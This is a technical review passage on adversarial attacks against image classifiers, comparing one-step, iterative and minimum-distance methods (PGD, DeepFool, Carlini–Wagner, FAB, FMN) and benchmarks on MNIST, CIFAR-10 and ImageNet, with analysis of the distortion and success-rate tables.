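In the three-class example (again without limits on pixel values), the best change for c = 0.2 is (0.3, 0.1), where the target's logit is only 1. At c = 0.4 the best change is (0.6, 0.2), where all three classes tie. This is the nearest point of the target region, and raising c further does not move the solution because f has already reached zero. On a deep network, however, a large c can lead gradient descent to a larger change than necessary, because its first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest and largely ignore distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always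 succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. For 70% of images, the smallest c that worked gave a distortion within 5% of the best found with any c, and for 98% the distortion was within 30% of the best.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took a more geometric route to the smallest change. Their algorithm applies the linear estimate of distance to every class and repeats it after every move:

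1. For each class k other than the source s, compute the gap |zₖ − zₛ| and the vector wₖ = ∇zₖ − ∇zₛ at the current image.
2. Find the class with the smallest estimated distance, |zₖ − zₛ| / ‖wₖ‖₂.
3. Move straight to the estimated boundary with that class, by adding |zₖ − zₛ| · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂² to the image.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to the first step.

The moves often converge to a point on the boundary, so the algorithm finally multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image across it. An L-infinity version divides by the L1 norm of wₖ in the second step and moves along the signs of wₖ in the third. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

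DeepFool is untargeted, which means a user cannot specify the class it should reach, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains. In the three-class example, the estimated L2 distance is 0.63 to the target but 0.45 to the third class, so DeepFool moves to (0.2, 0.4) and enters the third class's region. Its result is therefore evidence about the nearest boundary, whichever class lies beyond it. Later minimum-distance attacks, such as the one in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), add random restarts to widen the search.

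### What the corrections cost

Gradients account for most of the cost of these attacks, since each one requires a pass forwards through the network and another back.

| Attack | Targeted? | Seeks minimum distance? | Setting | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Either | No | Any budget | 1 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Yes | No | ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | 20 |
| PGD | Either | No | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7 or 20 |
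| PGD | Either | No | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 |
| DeepFool | No | Yes | Ten classes, under three rounds | Usually under 30 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Yes | Yes | MNIST, test of objectives | 200,000 |

Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps by judgement. They changed each pixel value by 1 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 when ε is 16. They wanted enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget, but few enough to attack all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. When ε is 16, a pixel needs 16 steps in one direction to reach the edge, so with 20 steps it can take two the wrong way and still get there.

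DeepFool needs few rounds, but each round requires a gradient for every class. On a 2015 laptop, it took 110 milliseconds per image for a small convolutional MNIST network, compared with 20 for the one-step attack and more than 4,000 for the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. With 1,000 classes, a full round would need 1,000 logit gradients, but the CleverHans version lets the user limit how many classes it considers.

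Carlini and Wagner's test takes a lot of computation because it runs 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps in each. Much of this was a precaution, because Adam came within 95% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. These steps cover only one target class, so attacking all nine wrong classes takes nine times as many.

Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing attacks by their number of iterations, because that number can leave out restarts and inner searches. Their benchmark counts every forward and backward pass and stops each attack at a common limit. It also saves the best adversarial example each attack finds, since many published implementations return only the last image, which may be worse.

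### Too few steps, or the wrong size

An attack that takes N steps of size α can't move any pixel by more than Nα. If this is less than the budget, an iterative attack may do worse than a single full-sized step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found an example with cybersecurity classifiers. PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than the one-step attack, and it became the stronger of the two only when the steps reached about 0.05.

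If the steps are too large, the attack jumps back and forth across the lowest point of the loss without settling there.

Croce and Hein found that no single fixed step size solved this. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off below the highest value they could reach by other means, so extra iterations helped little. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or the highest loss has stopped rising, it halves the step and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

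### Local minima

A gradient search can also settle at a local optimum that is not the best point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by running untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points.

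Auto-PGD later found higher losses on Mądry and colleagues' own networks, which weakens that conjecture. Many runs of one search method can reach similar losses that are all below the maximum. In the original experiments, more searching also lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained MNIST network, from 93.2% after one run of 40 steps to 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps, which use 50 times as many gradients.

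### The wrong loss

Even a perfect search can fail if it minimises the wrong quantity. In the three-class example with a budget of 0.7, the change (0.7, 0.1) reaches the target. But cross-entropy is lowest at about (0.7, −0.12), where the target's logit is 1.98 and the source's is 2, so the attack fails. The loss is 0.86 there and 0.91 at the successful change, whatever the step size or number of steps. This happens because lowering the third class's logit reduces cross-entropy even when the target's logit is already higher. The logit margin compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class. Within the same budget, the margin is best at (0.7, 0.15), where the target's logit is 2.25 and the other two are both 2.

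Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST instances, using the same search for each. These are their results for randomly chosen targets with the tanh substitution:

| Objective | Mean L2 distortion of successes | Target hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
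| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of a rescaled target probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 100% |

The low average for the gap between probabilities is misleading because it leaves out the 56% of attempts that failed, which were probably the harder ones. Among the objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy needed the largest changes. Its average change was 25% larger than the logit margin's for random targets and 29% larger for the hardest targets (7.76 against 6.03). All these averages are well above the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner report for their finished attack on MNIST, so the comparison between objectives is more informative than the absolute sizes.

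"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" argues that cross-entropy performs worse because no single penalty weight c works throughout the search. The target's logit rises almost linearly during the search, so its probability is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. A c large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary and makes the attack ignore distance there. This explanation is convincing for the objective based on 0.5 minus the target's probability, whose gradient is proportional to that probability. It is less convincing for cross-entropy, because the weights in its targeted gradient add up to 1 − pₜ, which is close to 1 at the unaltered image. Cross-entropy more likely performs worse because it keeps rewarding changes that the label doesn't require. In the three-class example, even with a perfect search, the smallest successful change has an L2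 length of 0.69 with cross-entropy as the penalty and 0.63 with the logit margin.

The logit margin is not always the better loss within a fixed budget. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100-step untargeted PGD with several losses on networks trained to resist attacks. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on all five MNIST networks, by at most 0.24 percentage points, while the logit margin was stronger on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.12% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but only 40.07% under the logit-margin attack. Rescaling the logits before each gradient computation brought accuracy under the cross-entropy attack down to 40.12%, so rounding errors explain almost all of that difference.

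Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, removes the dependence on scale by dividing one logit difference by another. Its targeted form is

−(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where s is the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The attack maximises this ratio. The numerator compares the target only with the correct class, so a positive value proves that the image has left the correct class's region but not that it has entered the target's. That is enough for Croce and Hein, who count any wrong label as a success.

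## Experiments that search for the smallest successful distortion

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner compared one-step and iterative targeted attacks on the same networks. They set no limit on how much each attack could change the image and recorded the smallest change that made the network predict the target class.

They attacked small convolutional networks that correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered test images on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, using the first 1,000 test images from each dataset. For the one-step attack, they searched for the smallest budget ε that produced the target label. They did the same for the iterative attack, with a step size of 1/256, or about one grey level. The third attack was an L-infinity version of their own method, which penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold until it can go no further. Each table cell gives the mean L-infinity distortion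 and then the target hit rate.

| Data | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One-step | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
| MNIST | Iterative | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
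| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |

The iterative attack reached the target every time under all three rules and made smaller changes. For random targets, the mean distortion fell from 0.26 to 0.19 on MNIST and from 0.029 to 0.014 on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack reached even the hardest of the nine wrong classes with a mean distortion of 0.023, or about six grey levels out of 255. The one-step attack reached the hardest class on about ten images, with a mean distortion of 0.34, about a third of the pixel range. A one-step attack's failure to reach a class is therefore very poor evidence that the class is far away.

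For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a large pre-trained network, classified correctly.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The three attacks tie at 0.004 when any wrong class counts as success, but that is a single grey level, so this column could hardly have shown a difference between them. With a chosen target, the gap between the one-step and iterative attacks is much wider than on the small images. The one-step attack reached about 20 of the 1,000 random targets, and its mean distortion over those successes was more than six times the mean for the iterative attack, which reached nearly all the targets. For the least likely class,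 the iterative attack needed three times the distortion of Carlini and Wagner's method.

### Why another step size would not have helped

Because Carlini and Wagner searched over ε, a badly chosen step size cannot explain most of the one-step failures. With random targets, no tested value of ε worked for 58% of the MNIST images and 49% of the CIFAR-10 images, so for these images the whole path must have missed the target's region, as it does in the three-class example. The search could have skipped a slice of the region too thin to contain any tested value, but that is unlikely to explain hundreds of failures. The region was reachable, since the iterative attack found it for every image.

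### Averages that leave out the failures

The mean distortions in both tables cover successful attacks only. This favours an attack that fails often, if it tends to fail on the harder cases. Suppose two attacks on five images need these distortions:

| Attack | A | B | C | D | E | Mean of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| One-step | 0.20 | 0.28 | fails | fails | fails | 0.24 |

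On images A and B, the only ones where both attacks succeed, the one-step attack needs twice as much distortion as the iterative attack (0.24 against 0.12). Its mean distortion is only a third higher.

Carlini and Wagner's figures for random targets probably understate the gap in the same way. On MNIST, the one-step mean of 0.26 covers only the 42% of images on which the attack succeeded, while the iterative mean of 0.19 covers all of them. The figures understate the gap only if one step succeeds more often when the target's region is close, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the averages alone.

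The easiest-target averages for CIFAR-10 may understate the distortion needed to change a correct classification. Carlini and Wagner note that the easiest target requires no change for the 20% of images that the network already misclassified. If the averages include those zeros, the iterative attack's mean for correctly classified images was about 0.010 rather than 0.0078.

### Attacks that follow the boundary

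Later minimum-distance attacks spend most of their steps close to the boundary, where each crossing can give a smaller distortion than the last. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced one of them, FAB, in 2019. Like DeepFool, FAB treats the nearest boundary as a flat surface at every step. DeepFool moves straight to that surface and can drift away from the original image, whereas FAB finds the points on the surface nearest to the current image and nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two, with a slight overshoot. If the label has changed, FAB saves the result, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. Over many rounds, the crossings tend to move along the boundary towards the original.

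On ordinary networks, FAB was faster than Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but found distortions of about the same size. Its mean L2 distortion on MNIST was 1.00, compared with 1.01 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and both attacks averaged 0.21 on CIFAR-10. With ten restarts, FAB took 161 seconds to process 1,000 MNIST images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 944. The distances differed much more on an MNIST network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, where FAB averaged 1.12 and the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 1.76.

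Even that difference is too small, because the means again leave out failures. At an L2 budget of 3, the Carlini–Wagner attack left the network with 46.8% accuracy. If it had eventually succeeded on all those digits, at distances just above 3, its mean would have been over 2.1, not the reported 1.76. The median avoids this problem because a failure can count as a distance larger than any other. Based on the accuracies at each budget, the median distance was between 2.5 and 3 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and between 1 and 1.5 for FAB with 100 restarts.

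In 2021, Pintor, Roli and colleagues reported medians of this kind in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. They counted a failed attack as an infinite distance and an image that the network already misclassified as zero. Their attack, FMN, is a form of projected gradient descent whose budget changes at every step. Until the first success, FMN sets the budget from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After that, it shrinks the budget by a small percentage when the current image is adversarial and enlarges it by the same percentage when it is not. With a 5% adjustment, for example, a success at 0.200 lowers the budget to 0.190, and a failure at 0.190 raises it to 0.1995. The percentage declines during the run, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller amounts while the gradient steps search for a closer crossing.

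Pintor and colleagues tested both targeted and untargeted attacks, and one of their MNIST networks had the same architecture as Carlini and Wagner's. On that network, FMN's median targeted distortion in L-infinity was 0.201, against 0.202 for the best competing attack. In L2 it was 2.28, against 2.33 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. FMN needed about 11 queries to the network to come within 10% of its final L2 distance, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed about 100. These medians are slightly lower than a single setting would give, because Pintor and colleagues ran each attack with many settings and kept the best result for each image. With one setting for the whole dataset, the L2 medians were 2.30 for FMN and 2.50 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

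Five years of better search methods lowered the estimated L2 distance on an ordinary MNIST network by about 2% with the best settings. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median distance for targeted attacks fell from 6.97 with the Carlini–Wagner attack to 1.89 with FMN. Older distance estimates are probably still close to what a newer attack would find for undefended networks, but they may be several times too large for defended ones.

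### Benchmarks since 2024

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares one-step and minimum-distance attacks on a single scale. Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack at up to ten distortion budgets, doubling or halving the budget until it brackets the smallest successful one, then narrowing the range. It therefore tests the one-step attack much as Carlini and Wagner did, except that it counts any wrong label as a success.

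The benchmark scores each attack by its optimality. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and set a cutoff at the largest of these distances. An attack's credit for each image is the amount by which its distance falls below the cutoff. Its optimality is its total credit divided by the total for the pooled best distances. If the best distances for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, they earn credits of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. An attack that needs 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for the first three images and fails on the last earns 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0, so its optimality is 50%. An attack cannot improve its score by failing on hard images, because a failure earns no credit.

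These are the L-infinity results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with the best implementation of each attack:

| Attack | Success rate | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, aimed at several classes in turn | 100% | 99.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 98.4% |
| FAB | 100% | 97.7% |
| FMN | 100% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 67.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity | 100% | 61.0% |
| One-step | 99.8% | 56.2% |

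The one-step attack matches the others in success rate, but its optimality shows that it usually crossed the boundary much farther out than necessary. This agrees with the easiest-target results from 2016, where one step succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images but needed almost twice the iterative attack's distortion. The simplest iterative method closes nearly the whole gap, so on an undefended network most of the benefit comes from recomputing the gradient, and little from the refinements in FAB and FMN.

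The Carlini–Wagner attack's low score may be partly due to the limit on passes, since the method repeats its search many times. Scores also depend on the implementation. In L2, on the same network, FMN scored 97.6% with its original code and 66.2% with the version in Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks. Differences in implementation may also affect older comparisons. When Carlini and Wagner reimplemented DeepFool, its mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was five times that of their own attack (0.85 against 0.17). In the FAB experiments, which used a library version of DeepFool and a different network, DeepFool's mean distortion was only a third larger (0.28 against 0.21).

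FAB failed severely on one CIFAR-10 network, whose defence obscures gradients. Its two better implementations changed the label of at least 97% of images, but FAB's L-infinity optimality was below 1%. On the same network, the one-step attack's optimality was 51.8% and FMN's was 81.1%. The paper that introduced FAB had presented it as resistant to gradient masking, and one of its examples was a network with very large logits that kept 90.2% accuracy against PGD but only 0.3% against FAB. The two results are compatible because multiplying the logits by a constant leaves FAB's flat approximation of the boundary unchanged, while gradients that point the wrong way put that approximation in the wrong place, and every later step depends on it.

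By 2026 the best single attacks performed so similarly that Scionis and colleagues began combining them. They used a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-distance attacks, including FMN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its own distortion budget. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. With 12,000 queries per image, the L2 combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 networks, and the L-infinity combination did so on 10. At AutoAttack's usual distortion budgets, the L2 combination lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, while the L-infinity combination lowered it by 0.2 points less.

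The procedure could also allocate queries to targeted runs, which received 4,700 of the 12,000 in L2 but only 100 in L-infinity. Targeting particular classes evidently helped to find nearby boundaries in L2 but added almost nothing to random restarts in L-infinity. As in AttackBench, any wrong label counted as a success, so neither benchmark has a counterpart to Carlini and Wagner's success rates for random and hardest targets.

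### Distances that can only be too large

All these distances are upper bounds on the true ones. As *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* explains, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, and exact methods need too much computation for large, normally trained networks. The error for any given image is unknown and can be large. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, at an L2 budget of 1.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 77.6% accuracy and FAB with 100 restarts left 12.2%, so most digits were closer to the boundary than the Carlini–Wagner result indicated.

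The error also affects comparisons between target classes. In Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST, the hardest target was about 1.8 times as far away as the easiest when measured with their own attack, and 1.9 times with the iterative attack. On CIFAR-10 the ratios were 2.1 and 2.9. Some of this spread must be real, but the hardest target is the largest of nine estimates that can err only upwards, so it is sometimes just the class whose distance the search overestimated most. The easiest target is the smallest of the nine, so it is less affected, but its estimate can still be too high. The iterative attack achieved a mean of 0.0078 for the easiest CIFAR-10 target, so the 0.0092 from Carlini and Wagner's own method was at least 18% too high.

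Rankings of networks have the same weakness. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after a test with few queries if its accuracy curve lies below that of an established defence tested with the full 12,000. More queries could only lower the new defence's curve. But a stronger attack could also lower the established defence's curve, so the shorter test ranks the two defences only relative to the attacks used.

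If accuracy stops falling as queries increase, this suggests but does not prove that the search has found nearly all the adversarial examples within the budget. When Scionis and colleagues raised the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000, accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks. But on one of those networks, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 29.6%, while the combined attacks had levelled off at 30.1%, so 12,000 queries had missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least a few images in that sample.

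## Experiments that fix the distortion and count successes

A test with a fixed distortion budget can directly measure how often an attack reaches a chosen class, which the recent benchmarks of smallest distortions do not. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) compared one-step and iterative targeted attacks this way in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, with L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

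They attacked four MNIST networks, labelled A to D, and three CIFAR-10 networks, drawing each target at random from the nine wrong classes. The iterative attack took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks lowered the cross-entropy loss for the target class. Each cell gives the target hit rate followed by the mean L2 distortion, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data | Network | One-step | Iterative |
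|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 30.1% (6.1) | 100% (4.7) |
| MNIST | B | 29.6% (6.2) | 100% (4.6) |
| MNIST | C | 33.2% (6.4) | 100% (4.6) |
| MNIST | D, no convolutions | 61.5% (6.4) | 100% (4.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 23.7% (1.72) | 100% (0.79) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-28-10 | 28.0% (1.72) | 100% (0.85) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 43.8% (1.72) | 99% (1.03) |

The iterative results come from smaller samples, 1,000 images on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, so a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 is consistent with a true rate of about 97%. That uncertainty is much smaller than the gap between the two attacks.

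An attack that pushed every image into a random wrong class would hit the target 11% of the time. One gradient therefore carries information about where the target's region lies, but on most of these networks the step still missed about 70% of the time. The budget was large enough to cross some boundary in most cases, because the untargeted one-step attack at the same budgets produced error rates of 68% to 98% on MNIST and 83% to 94% on CIFAR-10.

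The iterative attack also changed the images less. This budget allows a CIFAR-10 image to change by at most 1.74 in L2, and the one-step attack used almost all of that. On the two ResNets, the iterative attack needed about half. With the logit margin as its loss, it needed only 0.35 to 0.39, probably because further change no longer improves that loss once the target class leads.

### Why a better gradient would not have helped

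For a single step, the choice of loss hardly mattered on the four MNIST networks and the two ResNets. Hit rates with cross-entropy and with the logit margin differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, as the theory of the one-step attack predicts for confident networks. The largest difference was on the small CIFAR-10 network, which was also the least accurate: 43.8% with cross-entropy against 40.2% with the logit margin. Cross-entropy may have done better there because its gradient gives more weight to the other classes when a network is less confident.

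The precision of the gradient also mattered little. Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the one-step attack without access to gradients. They estimated the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel in turn and recording how the target's probability changed. On MNIST the estimate was crude, because they moved each pixel by as much as its whole range. Yet the attack reached the target for 30.0%, 29.5%, 34.1% and 61.4% of images on networks A to D, almost the same rates as with exact gradients.

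They also tried a step that doesn't use the network. It subtracts the average image of the source class from the average image of the target class and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of the difference. This reached the target more often than the gradient did on network B (35.5% against 29.6%) and almost as often on D (59.8% against 61.5%). It succeeded 15.0% of the time on A, 5.8% on C, and less than 3% on the CIFAR-10 networks.

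Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the decision boundaries of MNIST networks are more nearly perpendicular to the differences between class averages than those of CIFAR-10 networks are. The difference in distortion budgets weakens this comparison, because the MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The result for network B doesn't depend on comparing the datasets, and it shows that one gradient at the image was a poorer guide to the target's region than the difference between the two digits' average images.

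### Which wrong classes one step reaches

Random targets hide the differences between classes. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran the one-step attack on one MNIST image of a 1 towards each of the nine other digits, with budgets from 0.1 to 0.4 at intervals of 0.05. The attack reached 8 at a budget of 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and 2 and 3 at 0.3. It never reached 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9.

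Wei and colleagues also ran the untargeted one-step attack on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with a budget of 0.2, and recorded the class the classifier assigned to each digit after the attack.

| Source | Most common wrong label | Second most common | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (69.1%) | 8 (8.2%) | 5.8% |
| 1 | 8 (52.4%) | 2 (12.3%) | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5 (34.1%) | 8 (20.8%) | 22.9% |
| 3 | 5 (27.2%) | 2 (19.2%) | 17.8% |
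| 4 | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (11.0%) | 4.8% |
| 5 | 8 (34.1%) | 2 (14.2%) | 13.5% |
| 6 | 8 (30.7%) | 2 (21.7%) | 4.1% |
| 7 | 8 (38.5%) | 2 (31.4%) | 11.7% |
| 8 | 5 (38.0%) | 2 (20.1%) | 15.8% |
| 9 | 2 (33.6%) | 7 (21.0%) | 0.9% |

The most common wrong label is always 2, 5 or 8, and these three account for about 73% of all the errors. The table records only the labels reached after a step of 0.2, so it doesn't show which classes border on which. Wei and colleagues show one image of a 1 that kept its label after an untargeted step of 0.05, but was classified as a 7 at 0.1 and as an 8 at 0.2. The three steps lie along the same line, which passes from the region of 1 through the region of 7 into the region of 8, so a test at 0.2 alone would have missed the nearer region of 7.

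The network also chose many of the labels by only a small margin. Wei and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the network spread its probability over the ten digits. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 3.32 bits when all ten share it equally. After a step of 0.2, images of a 1 averaged 3.27 bits. Almost all the classes were close to a tie, so a slightly different step could easily have produced a different label.

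### An iterative attack that only adds ink

Wei and colleagues also tested the Jacobian-based attack, an iterative targeted attack with an L0 budget. At each step, it finds the pixel or pair of pixels whose brightening best raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. It sets those pixels to maximum brightness and recomputes the gradients. It stops if it has not succeeded after changing 15% of the image, or about 118 pixels.

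This attack made the classifier label images of a 1 as 8 in 97.0% of cases and as 2 in 85.6%. It also succeeded for between 41% and 51% of the images when the target was 4, 5 or 9, although the one-step attack had failed to produce these labels from the single image of a 1 at any budget. It failed for nearly every image when the target was 6 (3.0% success) or 0 (0.1%, or one image in 1,135). The average share of pixels it changed ranged from 2.9% for a target of 8 to the full 15% for a target of 0.

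One run from 1 to 8 shows how recomputing can help an attack reach its target through a third class. At the start, the logits were 788 for the 1, −507 for the 8 and −697 for the 4. Over the first eight steps, the lead of the 1 shrank but the label did not change. The 4 had the highest logit at the ninth step, and the 8 had the highest at the tenth. An attack that stopped at the first wrong label would have ended at the 4 without reaching the target.

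Resemblance between digits was a poor predictor of success. The attack turned 94.4% of 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of 7s into 9s, even though it can only add ink and closing the top of a 7 to make a 9 looks easier to a person. The easiest targets also changed with the length of training. When Wei and colleagues trained the network for ten passes through the data, the easiest targets were 2, 3 and 8. After thirty passes, they were 2, 4 and 5.

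### The ones that did not become zeros

In Wei and colleagues' most surprising result, the iterative gradient sign attack failed on all 1,135 test images of the digit 1 when the target was 0. They concluded that repeating small steps may not help when a single large step has already failed.

This conflicts with the searches for the smallest distortion. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reached all nine wrong classes from each of the first 1,000 MNIST test images, so it must have turned about a hundred 1s into 0s. It had no fixed limit on distortion, but the hardest target needed an average distortion of only 0.26. Bhagoji and colleagues did set a limit. Their targets were random, so about a dozen of their 1,000 images would have been 1s with 0 as the target, and the attack succeeded on all of them on all four networks. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025)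 reports an attack that uses only a network's output probabilities, without gradients, and reached the least likely class for all 100 images tried on MNIST and all 100 on CIFAR-10.

Wei and colleagues' own results provide the best evidence against the pessimistic conclusion. In their untargeted test with a budget of 0.2, a single step moved 6.8% of the 1s, about 77 images, into the region of 0. If both experiments used the same network, the iterative attack failed on these images even though a solution within 0.2 existed for each.

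The search must therefore be at fault, but it is hard to say where, because Wei and colleagues give neither the number of steps nor the budget for this run. They generally stop when the attack succeeds or when a person would notice that the digit has changed. They estimate that the change becomes noticeable at a distortion of about 0.4, which should have been ample.

The step size is also uncertain. They give a step of 0.005 for their untargeted iterative attack and report results after one, three and five steps. After one step, the attack had changed the label of 32.5% of the 1s and 26.1% of the 9s. Those rates would be very surprising on MNIST for a step of 0.005, which is little more than one grey level, because Carlini and Wagner needed an average distortion of 0.13 for even the easiest target. At a budget of 0.05, Wei and colleagues' one-step success rates were all below 35%, and 1 and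 9 were again among the most vulnerable digits. The reported results fit a step of 0.05 much better, so that was probably the true step, though this is an inference.

If the targeted run also took five steps, a step size of 0.005 would have limited the total change to 0.025, which would easily explain the failure. A step size of 0.05 would have allowed a total change of 0.25. The attack might still have failed on some 1s at that distance, but it is very unlikely that it would have failed on all 1,135.

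Rounding is another possible cause, though the entropy figures count against it. With logits as far apart as 788 and −507, a computer stores the target's probability as zero, and a program that takes the logarithm of that stored value gets no usable gradient. But logits hundreds of points apart could not produce the nearly equal probabilities that the entropy figures indicate. The cause remains unknown, and the 1,135 failures provide almost no evidence about the boundary.

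A larger study also makes unreachable targets look unlikely. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and measured the L2 distortion that attacks needed for a fixed success rate. Choosing the target added only a little distortion, and the added amount fell as the images grew larger. They argue that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that takes up a fair share of the space, so an attack aimed at one region should need little more distortion than an attack that accepts any region. That argument assumes that the images of a class are spread widely through the space, but they also found that real classes occupy ever smaller parts of it as resolution rises, so the experiments are better support than the theory.

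### Errors on ImageNet

Larger images do not rescue the one-step attack. On ImageNet, which also has a hundred times as many classes, Carlini and Wagner's version never reached the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues ran one-step and iterative attacks towards that class on all 50,000 validation images, but they measured the accuracy that remained and did not count target hits. These are their results for a normally trained Inception v3 network, which classified about 78% of the unaltered images correctly:

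| Budget (out of 255) | Iterative steps | One-step, least likely class | Iterative, least likely class | Iterative, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 20 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

At the smallest budget, where the iterative attack had time for only one or two corrections, it was already ahead of the single step by more than seven points. At a budget of 4, five steps left 5.5% accuracy and one step left 27.2%. Beyond that the one-step attack gained nothing from a larger budget. The same was true on a deeper network, where it left 30.0% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 31.6% at 16. (Kurakin and colleagues also attacked networks trained to resist one step, which behaved very differently.)

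An accuracy of 29.5% means an error rate of 70.5%, which counts all misclassifications, whether or not they landed in the target class. If Carlini and Wagner's result holds for this network too, almost none of the misclassified images were assigned to the target, the least likely class, and the rest were assigned to some third class. The targeted step still caused slightly more errors than the ordinary untargeted step, for which Kurakin and colleagues report error rates of 63% to 69%.

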